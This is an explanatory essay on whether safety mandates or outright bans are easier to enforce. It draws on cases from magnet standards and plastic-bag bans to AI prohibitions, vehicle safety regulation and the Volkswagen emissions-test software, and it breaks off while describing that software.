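# Are Safety Mandates Easier to Enforce than Technology Bans?

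## What a safety mandate and a ban are, and what it takes to enforce them

A safety mandate allows a dangerous technology on condition that it has certain features, passes certain tests or is handled in a certain way. A ban forbids people to make, hold, sell or use the technology, whatever its design. Governments have applied both to consumer goods, laboratories and weapons, and legislators are now considering both for artificial intelligence (AI). The choice usually depends on how much danger a society will accept, but it also depends on what inspectors, courts and treaty partners can do in practice. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises decision makers to look closely at how each alternative will be enforced before they choose one.

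### Where a mandate ends and a ban begins

Small, powerful magnets sold as desk toys can seriously injure a child who swallows two of them, because the magnets clamp together through the wall of the gut. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), a US federal rule, is a safety mandate that requires any loose magnet that fits inside a standard test cylinder to have a flux index (a measure of its pull) below 50. Companies may still sell larger or weaker magnets.

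California's 2014 law on plastic shopping bags is an example of a ban. It barred most grocery stores, convenience stores and liquor stores, among other shops, from handing out single-use plastic bags, according to *Single-Use Carryout Bag Ban*, an archived guide to the law from CalRecycle, the state's waste agency.

Neither example is purely a mandate or purely a ban. The most common magnetic ball, five millimetres across, has a flux index of 300 to 400, so the magnet standard outlaws the typical product. Zen Magnets, a Colorado seller, argued that an earlier version of the standard was really a ban. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck that version down on other grounds and left the question open. The distinction matters legally because *Banned hazardous products*, a section of the US Code, lets the Commission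 ban a product only if no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. The seller was partly right on the facts. The standard outlawed the balls most people were buying, but Commission staff found 2.5-millimetre balls that typically fell under the limit, so a lawful version existed.

Conversely, the bag law was a ban, but for shoppers it worked as a requirement that plastic bags be thick. It forbade "single-use" bags, a term that had to be defined, and thicker plastic bags counted as reusable. Shops could sell those for ten cents or more.

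Every mandate therefore forbids the version of a product that fails its standard, and most bans must define how the forbidden thing differs from similar things. AI rules fall along the same continuum. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts prohibitions into absolute and conditional ones, and classes 90 percent of the European Union's as conditional. Mandates and bans still differ in what they leave on the market. A mandate leaves lawful products, which a regulator can test, and lawful sellers, whom it can visit and fine. A complete ban removes both, which changes the enforcer's work at almost every stage.

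### What "easier to enforce" can mean

People who call one rule easier to enforce than another may have any of four things in mind:

- It costs the enforcer less in staff, tests and litigation.
- More of the people it binds obey it.
- Fewer serious breaches escape notice.
- It lasts longer under pressure from those who want it gone.

A rule can have high compliance and still achieve little. High compliance may only mean that the rule demands little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties, but argue that this is largely because states choose to write treaties that require only modest changes. A high compliance rate can also hide a single serious breach. If 99 out of 100 laboratories store a pathogen properly and the other lets it out, the rule has failed despite 99% compliance.

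A rule with a simple test can still be short-lived. The first magnet standard took effect in April 2015, and the court vacated it in November 2016. The judges objected to the evidence that the limit of 50 was needed, not to its use as a measurement. Of the 86 emergency-room reports behind the Consumer Product Safety Commission's estimate of injuries, only nine definitely involved magnet sets. The estimate also relied on data that ended in June 2012, just before enforcement of an older toy standard drove most large sellers out of the market and so weakened the case for a new rule. The Commission later reported appreciably fewer magnet ingestions in 2014–2016, when the standard had been announced or was in force, and a rise from 2017 to 2021. This pattern suggests that the standard worked, although other market changes, such as the move from shops to online sellers, could account for part of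 it.

A rule can also be easy to enforce in all these senses and do little good. An inspector can see at a glance what kind of bag a shop hands out. Yet Californians threw away 231,072 tons of plastic grocery and merchandise bags in 2021, a sharp increase since the ban took effect, according to OPB's *California's first plastic bag ban made things worse. Now it's trying again* (2024). The City of Hayward reports a rise from roughly 8 pounds per person in 2004 to 11 in 2021, and says that customers rarely used the thick bags more than once. The 2004 figure predates the law by ten years, so the comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, and weight is not the same as the number of bags. Still, a shop could fully comply and send more plastic to landfill than before. The Daily Journal's *What California's plastic bag ban reveals about regulating waste by material type* blames the state's decision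 to regulate the material people could see at the checkout as a stand-in for environmental harm. A visible target makes enforcement easier, but it is useful only if it tracks the harm.

### From defining a breach to correcting it

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to respond, applying them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. When comparing mandates with bans, it helps to split the early tasks into smaller steps. An enforcer has to define the breach, find it, attribute it to somebody, prove it, and then punish or correct it. Failure at any step can waste the work done on the others.

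The usual difficulty in defining a breach of a mandate is deciding which products the mandate covers. The toy standard that preceded the magnet rule set the same limit of 50, but only for products "designed, manufactured, or marketed" as playthings for children under 14. Some sellers of the strong magnets responded by adding new labels and marketing restrictions rather than weakening the magnets. The Commission therefore wrote the 2014 standard to also cover magnets "commonly used" for entertainment, so that sellers could not escape it by declaring some other purpose. With a ban, the difficulty is separating the banned products from those that remain legal, as with the thick bags. California took ten years to pass a law that closed that gap, and shops could go on selling the thick bags until January 2026.

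Breaches of a mandate can be hard to detect because compliant and non-compliant goods are sold side by side and may look identical. Some sets of 2.5-millimetre magnets were advertised as having a flux index below 50, and most of the individual balls met that limit. But many sets failed in the Commission's laboratory because at least one ball exceeded it, which nobody could have seen by looking. A ban on the whole class would have made the testing unnecessary, since any ball on sale would have been a breach. But a ban also gives sellers a reason to hide, and bans often don't specify who will look for them. Schwab and colleagues examined 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that 56 percent don't specify who would detect a breach. The share is higher among absolute prohibitions,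 where 27 of 39 have no detection mechanism. These figures cover the legal texts and not police practice, and many absolute bans are in criminal codes that rely on complaints and ordinary policing. Those methods are poorly suited to detecting a breach with no victim to complain.

Enforcing either rule requires identifying who broke it. Reports of swallowed magnets commonly lack the detail needed to identify the brand, so the Commission often cannot obtain the product and test it. Online sellers also change quickly. Of 69 sellers of magnet sets that a contractor identified in late 2018, only nine were still selling them in 2020, and 29 new ones had appeared. A mandate can reduce this problem by making registration or a maker's mark a condition of sale, which a ban cannot do because it allows no legal sales. Attribution is even harder when the suspect is a state, which can deny knowledge or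 blame a private company.

To prove a breach of a mandate, an enforcer typically needs a sample, a prescribed test and a result that holds up when challenged. What an enforcer needs to prove a breach of a ban depends largely on whether the ban covers an object or a use. If it covers the object itself, possession may be enough. Of the 127 AI prohibitions, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. An enforcer can test a system for a banned capability before release, but can prove a banned use only after it happens, by reconstructing what someone did with an otherwise legal system.

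**Punishing or correcting it.** A firm that breaches a mandate can often fix the product and keep selling it, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Under a ban, no fix makes the product legal, so a firm whose whole business depends on it has more reason to fight. The magnet sellers' response only partly supports this. In May 2012 the Commission demanded safety information from the thirteen leading distributors, and by July ten had agreed to stop importing and distributing the sets. The Commission brought administrative complaints against the other three. Two later settled, but Zen Magnets kept fighting and brought down the national standard.

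### Checking the product and checking the conduct

How hard a breach is to find depends heavily on whether examining the product can reveal it. If a rule requires every new car to have seat belts of a certain strength, an inspector can buy a car, look for the belts and pull on them with a machine until they break. The inspector doesn't need to know the maker's intentions or see its records. This is an artifact check, in which the enforcer examines or tests the product to learn whether someone kept the rule.

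A safety rule may require a laboratory to heat its infectious waste long enough to kill the pathogens in it. An inspector may have nothing to examine once the bags have left the building. A bag still on the premises may reveal little, because the usual indicator tape changes colour when it gets hot and does not prove that the heat reached the middle of the load. The inspector has to read the steriliser's logs, interview staff and watch them work. This is a process check, which relies on records, premises or conduct because the product does not show whether anyone followed the rule. One technology can need both kinds of check. Testing a seat belt's strength is an artifact check, but finding out whether drivers wear it requires watching them on the road.

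*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when regulators end up depending on process checks. A rule can prescribe how a firm plans, what equipment it uses or actions it takes, or what results it achieves. Prescribing results works well if the government can measure them easily. Prescribing equipment works well if firms are alike and their technology is stable. If results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, the government may do better to require each firm to write its own safety plan, and then inspect the plan and the records itself.

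American meat inspection moved in this direction in the 1990s. Inspectors had long looked at carcasses and smelled them, a routine known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each, monitor them and keep records. Inspectors may read the plans and records, and may still check the artifact itself, by taking samples, to test the paperwork. The method's weakness is that a firm that resents the cost may write a plan and not follow it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators must be able to make firms carry out their plans as well as write them.

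Bans also need process checks when the forbidden activity leaves no distinctive physical evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment, with inspectors at an AI data centre, who would find no physical difference between permitted and prohibited computations.

### Enforcement at home and between states

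Inside a country, the enforcer has legal authority over the people it regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress established in 1972, combines monitoring, investigation, standard-setting and enforcement. Companies must report to the Commission if they learn that a product may breach a standard or create an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The Commission can order a seller to stop distributing a hazardous product and to recall what it has already sold. Other regulators can impose fines or withdraw licences, and courts can enforce regulators' decisions. Courts also restrain regulators, as the magnet case shows, so the enforcer has to prove both that its rule is justified and that somebody broke it.

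States that sign a treaty have no such authority over them, or only a weak one, so they must do most of the enforcing themselves. Their main tools are reciprocity (ceasing to keep their own side of the bargain), sanctions such as trade restrictions, and withdrawal from the agreement. All of these have disadvantages for the state that uses them, and withdrawal also frees the violator from the agreement. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone will not deter a government, which must also expect the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go beyond that. The problem was still under discussion forty years later,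 when an arms-control journal published Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. A domestic regulator that finds a breach has a procedure to follow, whereas a government that finds a treaty violation may have to choose among responses that all have disadvantages for it, while its allies doubt the evidence.

### Four questions for any rule

How easily a mandate or ban can be enforced depends first on what someone must observe, such as the strength of a magnet, a laboratory's practices, a missile in its silo, or a computation inside a chip.

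Enforcement also depends on who is observing and what access they have. The maker, a regulator, a private auditor and a rival state will see different things, and a law may require evidence that none of the outsiders can get. *Position* (2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access implied by the evidence an AI rule accepts and the access independent evaluators routinely receive.

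Enforcement also involves the cost of finding out that someone has probably broken the rule and the cost of proving it to a court, regulator or treaty body. A ban may have a lower finding cost than a more detailed rule but a higher proving cost, or the reverse. Either cost can be high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI organisations. Periodic visits are cheaper but leave periods when no inspector is present.

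Finally, enforcers must discover violations early enough to limit the harm. American regulators learned about the magnets largely from injured children, but they could still act before most of the harm was done, because each injury was separate and the products could be recalled. Once a pathogen has escaped or a rival has deployed a weapon, it may be too late to correct the violation, even if every offender is eventually caught.

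## Why a ban can be cheaper to enforce than a finer rule, and when it is not

Economists generally prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because a tax lets people continue when the activity's value to them exceeds the harm it does. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, accept that logic but show that a ban can be the better choice once enforcement costs are included.

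Glaeser and Shleifer's simplest example is the American "blue laws", which forbid liquor sales on Sundays. A state could instead put an extra tax on Sunday sales, so that anyone who badly wanted a bottle could still buy one. But a shopkeeper could then record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to find out. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbours and competitors can check this too, but they can't tell whether a shop has paid its tax. Glaeser and Shleifer think their argument matters most where enforcement relies on such people, as zoning rules rely on neighbours.

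Glaeser and Shleifer compare a limit on quantity with a tax. They do not discuss safety mandates, but their argument can reasonably be extended to them insofar as a mandate, like a tax, leaves lawful and unlawful sellers trading side by side. Seeing a sale is then not enough to show an enforcer that the seller has broken the rule.

### The model in numbers

The model has two types of firm that do equal harm. One gains more from operating than the harm it does, and the other gains less. An enforcer, who may be an official, a rival or a neighbour, earns a reward for each conviction, such as a promotion or the removal of a competitor. Proving a breach of either rule is costly. Finding a breach of the quantity limit, which in the model is a complete ban, costs nothing because the firm operates in plain view, but finding a breach of the finer rule is also costly.

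Suppose that half the firms gain 10 from operating, half gain 2, and each does harm of 8. If they all operate, the average gain is 6, so the average net result is minus 2. An enforced ban closes every firm and brings the result to 0. An enforced tax of 8 closes only the firms that gain 2. The rest each produce a net benefit of 2, which averages to 1 across all the original firms. If enforcement cost nothing, the tax, which is the finer rule, would be the best of the three options.

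Suppose that proof costs 3 and that finding a breach of the finer rule costs another 4. With a reward of 5, an enforcer gains 2 on each case under the ban but would lose 2 on each case under the finer rule, even if every firm searched was cheating. So nobody enforces the finer rule, all the firms operate, and the result is minus 2. At that reward the ban is the better choice, although it closes firms worth keeping. With a reward of 9, enforcers will pursue breaches of the finer rule too, and it beats the ban. With a reward below 3, they will enforce neither.

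Even with a reward of 9, many firms disobey the finer rule. A conviction is worth 6 to the enforcer after the cost of proof, and each search costs 4, so searching is profitable only while at least 4/6, or two thirds, of the operating firms are cheating. If fewer cheated, enforcers would stop searching and cheating would rise again. Such cheating does little damage under a pollution tax, because a firm that evades the tax pollutes no more than one that pays it, and the risk of a fine still deters low-gain firms from operating. Under a safety mandate, however, cheating firms leave out the safety feature, so the same share of cheating could cancel most of the benefit.

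The model also treats money spent on searching and proving as a transfer rather than a loss, which makes the finer rule look better than it is. Suppose those costs are counted as losses and the fine is 16. Enforcers then have to search half the operating firms to make the expected fine equal the tax of 8. A search costs 6 on average, since looking costs 4 and two cases in three also need proof, which costs 3. Averaged over all the firms, including those that closed, the cost is 1.5, more than the finer rule's supposed gain of 1. A fine of 48 would cut the cost to 0.5 and make the finer rule the better choice again, provided that firms gaining 10 could pay it.

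Glaeser and Shleifer argue that paying enforcers more to solve the problem would also tempt them to bring false cases. They add that a simple rule helps judges and senior officials check the enforcers. They concede that crude limits invite evasion, as when Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad and the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

### Phones at the wheel and boats in reserves

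American laws on phone use by drivers offer a rough test of whether a broad ban is easier to enforce than a narrow one. Some states forbid only texting or only calls, while others forbid drivers to hold a phone for almost any purpose. Under a texting ban, an officer who sees a driver holding a phone still has to establish what the driver was doing with it. Some bans cover only young drivers, and Medical Xpress (2018), reporting on a study of these laws, notes that under universal bans police don't have to judge a driver's age from afar.

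Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Bans on Cellphone Use While Driving and Traffic Fatalities*, compared death rates across the fifty states from 1999 to 2016. Comprehensive bans were associated with a driver death rate 7 percent lower than no ban, while none of the narrower bans made a clear difference. This gives limited support to the theory that broad bans are easier to enforce, because a comprehensive ban also forbids more and might save more lives even if police enforced every law equally well. Total deaths, which include passengers and pedestrians, did not clearly fall. The driver death rate was still 5 percent lower under comprehensive bans that required police to have another reason to stop a car for at least some of the forbidden uses, which suggests that easier policing explains only part of the effect.

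Arizona's ban on holding a phone while driving shows that breaches of a simple rule can still be hard to see. The state began fining drivers for it in 2021. By 2024 drivers were spending 26 percent less time on handheld calls, according to IIHS's *Arizona’s ‘no holding’ law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025), a study by an insurers' road-safety institute that used phone data and compared the trend with Nevada's. But typing and scrolling hardly changed, although they also require holding the phone. One likely reason is that a phone at a driver's ear is easier to see than one in the driver's lap. The institute itself points to weak enforcement, since police citations fell by a third between 2021 and 2024.

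Satellites have made some fishing bans very cheap to check. In a marine reserve that forbids all industrial fishing, any industrial boat seen fishing is breaking the rule, whatever its licence or gear. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, searched satellite observations of such reserves and found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, one-ninth the density in unprotected national waters. Reserves with weaker rules had about eight times as many detections as those with bans, according to National Fisherman's *How satellites and AI track illegal fishing in protected oceans*. That article warns, however, that governments may have put the strict reserves where few boats went anyway. Research described in the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected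 areas goes unmonitored* supports this explanation. The satellite counts therefore show that outsiders can check such a ban cheaply, but not that the ban keeps the boats away.

### When the ban is the rule with hidden breaches

Glaeser and Shleifer's ranking assumes that breaches of a ban cost nothing to find. That holds for a liquor shop, which customers have to be able to find, but not for a drug laboratory. Suppose that finding hidden production costs 6, while seeing that a product on sale lacks a safety feature costs nothing. If proof still costs 3, the ranking reverses and the safety mandate is cheaper to enforce than the ban.

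| Rule and type of breach | Finding cost | Proving cost | Reward an enforcer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, production in the open | 0 | 3 | more than 3 |
| Finer rule, breach hidden | 4 | 3 | more than 7 |
| Ban, production hidden | 6 | 3 | more than 9 |
| Safety mandate, missing feature visible | 0 | 3 | more than 3 |

With a reward of 5, enforcers would now pursue breaches of the mandate and ignore breaches of the ban. If finding offenders has a cost, a ban also cannot clear the market completely, because enforcers rewarded only for convictions stop searching once offenders become rare.

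So breaches of a ban are easy to find when the forbidden activity is conspicuous and no lawful activity looks like it. For a mandate, it helps if the required feature is visible on the product, which it was not with the small magnets. In agreements between states, how hard breaches are to find also depends on distinguishability (how easily a forbidden use of a technology can be told from a permitted one) and integration (how widely the technology is used, and so how much else an inspection would reveal).

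### Why "no gas" lasted and "some gas" would not have

A domestic regulator can write down what counts as a breach, but enemies at war often have to agree on limits without negotiating. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers why the combatants of the Second World War did not use poison gas in battle. They might have settled on a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some partial limits might have been fairer in their effect on the outcome. But each would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances, and each side could only have guessed which version the other had in mind. "No gas" was "simple and unambiguous". Schelling concludes that limits reached without negotiation have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not merely in degree.

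The advantage here is that an all-or-nothing limit makes a breach easy to define, whereas in the liquor example a breach was easy to find by driving past the shop. If the rule is "no gas", the first gas shell is a breach. If the rule is "some gas", an army that has just been attacked with gas must work out whether the attack was within the limit, and the attacker can always claim that it was. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, arguing that if an enemy will tolerate ten bombs, it is hard to say why it should not tolerate eleven. The passages are reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026).

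The same passages show how much the success of the gas limit depended on what it restricted. A 1925 treaty had already outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thinks this does not explain the restraint, because the only real sanction was the threat of retaliation in kind. That threat required each side to have gas. The limit covered only the use of gas, which the victims would notice at once. A ban on possession would have been just as simple to state but far harder to check.

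All-or-nothing limits also rule out harmless cases, just as the ban in the model closes firms worth keeping. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument, he says, because they felt that even good nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

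A clear rule also needs defending, because an opponent can look for the case where breaking it seems most reasonable and use that case as a precedent. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State for much of the 1950s, thought the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and wanted to remove it. The United States considered using atomic bombs to save French forces besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, and Schelling cites evidence that Dulles saw this partly as a chance to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

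### When buyers will pay more

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) reply directly to Glaeser and Shleifer in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. Using illegal drugs as their example, they point out that governments usually have to spend heavily to find and punish illegal producers. They identify a second cost, which depends on the buyers.

Enforcement against suppliers works by raising their costs. Suppliers lose goods to the police, risk prison and pay for concealment, and they raise prices to cover these costs. How far purchases fall depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in purchases when the price changes by one percent. Estimates for illegal drugs are rough but centre on about one half. At that elasticity, a crackdown that raises the price by 10 percent cuts purchases by about 5 percent, so buyers spend about 4.5 percent more.

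In a competitive trade, what buyers spend equals what suppliers spend on production, smuggling, hiding and punishment. If buyers can't easily switch to something else, a partly successful crackdown draws more resources into the illegal business, and the suppliers who escape arrest have more money to corrupt officials. The government's costs also rise faster, because the trade it has to police shrinks slowly. If buyers can easily switch, the opposite happens. The trade shrinks quickly, and enforcement may even become cheaper as it gets tougher. All else equal, a ban on a desk toy should cost much less to enforce than a ban on a drug that its users crave.

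Becker and colleagues compare prohibition with a tax on legal production. Under a tax, the police only have to make illegal production more expensive than legal production plus the tax, since any producer can choose to operate legally. If they succeed, nobody keeps producing illegally, and most of the cost of catching people disappears.

The same reasoning applies to a safety mandate, with the cost of the safety feature in place of the tax. Suppose a product costs 10 to make without the feature and 12 with it. If penalties and risks add 3 to the cost of illegal production, breaking the rule costs 13 and complying is cheaper. Under a ban, the same penalties would leave the illegal product on sale at 13, and everyone willing to pay that price would still buy it. A mandate loses this advantage as the safety feature becomes more expensive, and a requirement that no maker can afford to meet is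 effectively a ban.

The gap in this argument is also where the two papers really disagree. Becker and colleagues assume that the government can put the same pressure on illegal producers when a legal trade exists alongside them, but in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a legal trade makes illegal producers hard to find.

### What a lawful market gives an enforcer

A ban also changes who is in the business. Becker and colleagues note that when the United States prohibited alcohol, most of the legal producers left, and companies more skilled at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Fines do little to deter such suppliers. Some cannot pay, so the state has to imprison them, which costs more. A lawful manufacturer is easy to find and usually has assets and legal income to lose.

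Lawful manufacturers also have a reason to report cheats, who undercut them. The European Union is phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate, by giving companies quotas that shrink over time. Smuggling grew after the first big cut in 2018. In response, the manufacturers' trade group, EFCTC, hired Kroll, a corporate investigations firm, and opened a confidential line on which anyone could report a suspicious offer, described in its *European Fluorocarbon Producers Sponsor Illegal Trade Action Line*. Cooling Post's *Illegal HFC still entering the EU* reports that Kroll followed up 228 tips between March and December 2019, and that online marketplaces received 444 requests to take down listings. The manufacturers have an interest in making the illegal trade look large, but they paid for detective work that customs officers would otherwise have had to do.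 Under a complete ban, only the makers of substitutes would have had a similar motive.

In the same market, legal trade can hide illegal trade. Many of the smugglers are themselves licensed traders, according to TRT World, and a licensed company can exceed its quota, which is very hard to prove. EIA's *Fakes Frauds and F Gases* (2026), by a group that investigates environmental crime, describes traders who label newly made gas as reclaimed. Once a cylinder is inside the EU, nobody further down the supply chain has to show that it came under a quota. Finding a cylinder therefore doesn't establish a breach, as it would if the gas were wholly banned. The group recommends better tracing of supplies and more digital records, which would lower the cost of finding breaches without banning the gas.

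Ivory is a more direct test of whether legal supply drives out illegal supply. Governments banned the international trade in 1989. In 2008 they allowed China and Japan to make a one-time purchase from African stockpiles, partly in the hope of undercutting poachers. Field teams were already recording what share of the dead elephants they found had been killed illegally. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) used these records to estimate that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66 percent when the sale was announced. The paper suggests that legal sales made smuggled ivory easier to pass off as legal and may have made buying ivory more respectable.

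The estimate is disputed. Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data, while 24 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses. A World Bank blog post reports a reanalysis by another researcher, Underwood, in which the effect no longer held once each site was weighted by its number of carcasses. Hsiang and Sekar have defended their work and say they never claimed the sale was the only cause. A one-off sale is also a poor model of a permanent mandate with licensed sellers. But even if the sale did not increase poaching, there is little evidence that it reduced poaching. A legal market helps an enforcer only if legal goods are easy to tell from illegal ones, and tusks look much the same whether the elephant died naturally or a poacher shot it.

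## Vehicle standards: requirements checked on the product, and how Volkswagen passed the test

An inspector can usually tell whether a car complies by examining it, which was not true of ivory, and every car carries a number that identifies its maker. The United States has enforced safety standards for new cars since 1968, long enough to show how cheaply regulators can check a product and how a manufacturer can defeat the check.

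### From the maker's label to the recall

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set minimum requirements for brakes, seat belts, fuel tanks and many other parts of a vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces them under a 1966 law that requires it to state each standard in objective terms. Many standards therefore specify a test and the result a vehicle must achieve. In the frontal crash test, for example, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the standard limits the forces measured in the crash dummies.

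No official has to approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) describes a self-certification system in which the maker declares that each vehicle complies and must take "reasonable care" in doing so.

The agency checks some of these declarations afterwards. Each year its compliance office selects vehicles and buys them from ordinary dealers, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, so that the laboratory tests the same car a customer would get. Contractors follow a published test procedure. If a car fails, the maker may examine it, review the instruments' calibration and question the laboratory's staff. Agency engineers then decide whether the failure strongly indicates a breach, and the office may tell the maker that it should recall the model. A maker that refuses faces an initial decision against it, a public hearing and a final decision. Few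 cases go that far, partly because both sides can examine the same car and measurements.

A car can also be dangerous without breaching any standard. A maker that learns of a safety defect must report it to the agency within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge. This part of the system depends on what the maker discloses. General Motors sold cars for about a decade with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The standard crash tests had not revealed the fault, but some of the company's engineers knew of trouble with the switch years before it began recalling the cars in 2014. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths.

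The ceiling on fines is low for a large carmaker. eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* gives a maximum of $27,874 for each vehicle and about $139 million for a related series of violations, which a maker reaches at 5,000 vehicles. If it has sold a million faulty cars, the largest possible fine is about $139 a car, which may be less than the cost of the repair. The ceiling for General Motors in 2014 was $35 million, although the company later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

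Makers nevertheless recall many cars. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Breaches of a standard accounted for 242 of the recalls and 7.5 million of the vehicles, and defects for the rest. Makers began 226 of those 242 recalls without the agency's influence. The agency influenced only 102 of the 891 recalls, but these were larger on average and covered 14.8 million vehicles, just over half the total, up from 30 percent in 2024.

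The system has produced these results with little checking. In the 1980s GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had not tested 10 of its 39 testable standards for at least six years and had never tested three others. Some cases took as long as seven years to resolve. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in NHTSA's Training and Guidance*, found that the compliance office had no documented procedures or training for reviewing its contractors' test reports.

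### Approval before sale

The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority must approve a design before the maker may sell it. The maker can apply to the authority of any member state, and a testing firm designated by that authority runs or witnesses the tests. One country's approval holds throughout the Union. The maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type.

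Type approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it, whereas American sampling finds problems after the cars are on the road. But type approval mostly checks a few early vehicles, which the maker supplies. Makers also pay the testing firms and can choose which country to apply in, so a strict authority may lose business to a lenient one. Until 2020, EU law set no minimum number of checks on cars already on sale.

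For exhaust emissions, the American system is closer to the European one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify each model before sale, although it relies largely on the maker's own test results. Volkswagen's diesels therefore received official approval in both the United States and Europe.

### What the standards achieved, and why makers comply

Vehicle safety features prevented more than 860,000 deaths in the United States between 1968 and 2019, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. The announcement credits the standards with all of them, but the figure includes deaths prevented by features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the features saved 40,099 lives in 2019, 27,723 through the standards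 and 12,376 through voluntary adoption. Its yearly figures for the standards alone add up to about 552,000 lives since 1968.

These are the agency's estimates of its own work, and they depend on assumptions about what makers would have fitted anyway. They also depend on belt use, which rose greatly over the period. Simons and colleagues estimated that the features cost $38 billion in 2019, including the fuel needed to carry their weight, and that the benefits were 23 times as large, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimates were considerably wrong. Americans bought about 17 million new cars and light trucks that year, which puts the cost at roughly $2,200 per vehicle. A maker that left the features out would have saved little compared with what it risked.

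The car industry is also unusually easy to monitor. A dozen or so companies sell most cars, and they build each model in large numbers to one design, so a laboratory that crashes one car may learn something about several hundred thousand others. Anyone can buy a car and test it, as insurers and consumer groups do. Owners register their cars with the state, which makes them easy to find when a part needs replacing. On average, makers repaired 73 percent of the vehicles in their 2024 recalls. The averages for tyres, child seats and other equipment ranged from 12 to 57 percent, and NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to vehicle registration.

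Above all, makers need access to the American market. They cannot legally sell cars they know violate a standard, and halting sales of a popular model can cost far more than the maximum fine. They also face lawsuits from people injured by their cars. These pressures support the argument that lawful manufacturers with assets to lose are easier to police than illegal ones.

### The seat-belt interlock

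A rule can have all these advantages and still fail. By the early 1970s new American cars had seat belts, but most people did not wear them. The agency therefore required 1974 models without airbags or other automatic protection to have an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. An inspector could check it in a few seconds by sitting in the car and turning the key. Makers fitted the device, and belt use in the new cars was much higher than in older ones.

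Many drivers hated the interlock. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could set off the sensor, and a faulty interlock could leave a driver stranded. Some owners disconnected the device or fastened the belt and sat on it. Drivers also complained to Congress, which in October 1974 barred the agency from requiring either an interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. That was little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, and the agency still may not require an interlock.

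Breaches of the rule had been easy to find and prove. Carmakers had to obey it, but it failed because it also affected drivers, who were voters. The measures that eventually worked were harder to check. From 1984, states passed laws requiring people to wear belts, and police enforced them by looking into passing cars. About nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear a belt.

### How the software recognised a test

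Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. When Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States in 2008, the US limit for NOx was 0.07 grams per mile, far stricter than Europe's. The cars could meet it, but only with drawbacks for their owners. In some models, cleaning the exhaust used extra fuel and put more strain on the soot filter. Others used a urea solution, which drivers would have had to refill between services.

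Approval tests took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published second-by-second schedule of speeds with the car on rollers. Such a test is easy to repeat and hard to dispute, but it is also easy to recognise, because the steering wheel hardly moves while the wheels turn, and the speed follows a pattern that no real journey would match for long. Volkswagen's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Analysts who later examined the code found that it also compared the distance the car had covered with the distance it would have covered by that point in an official test.

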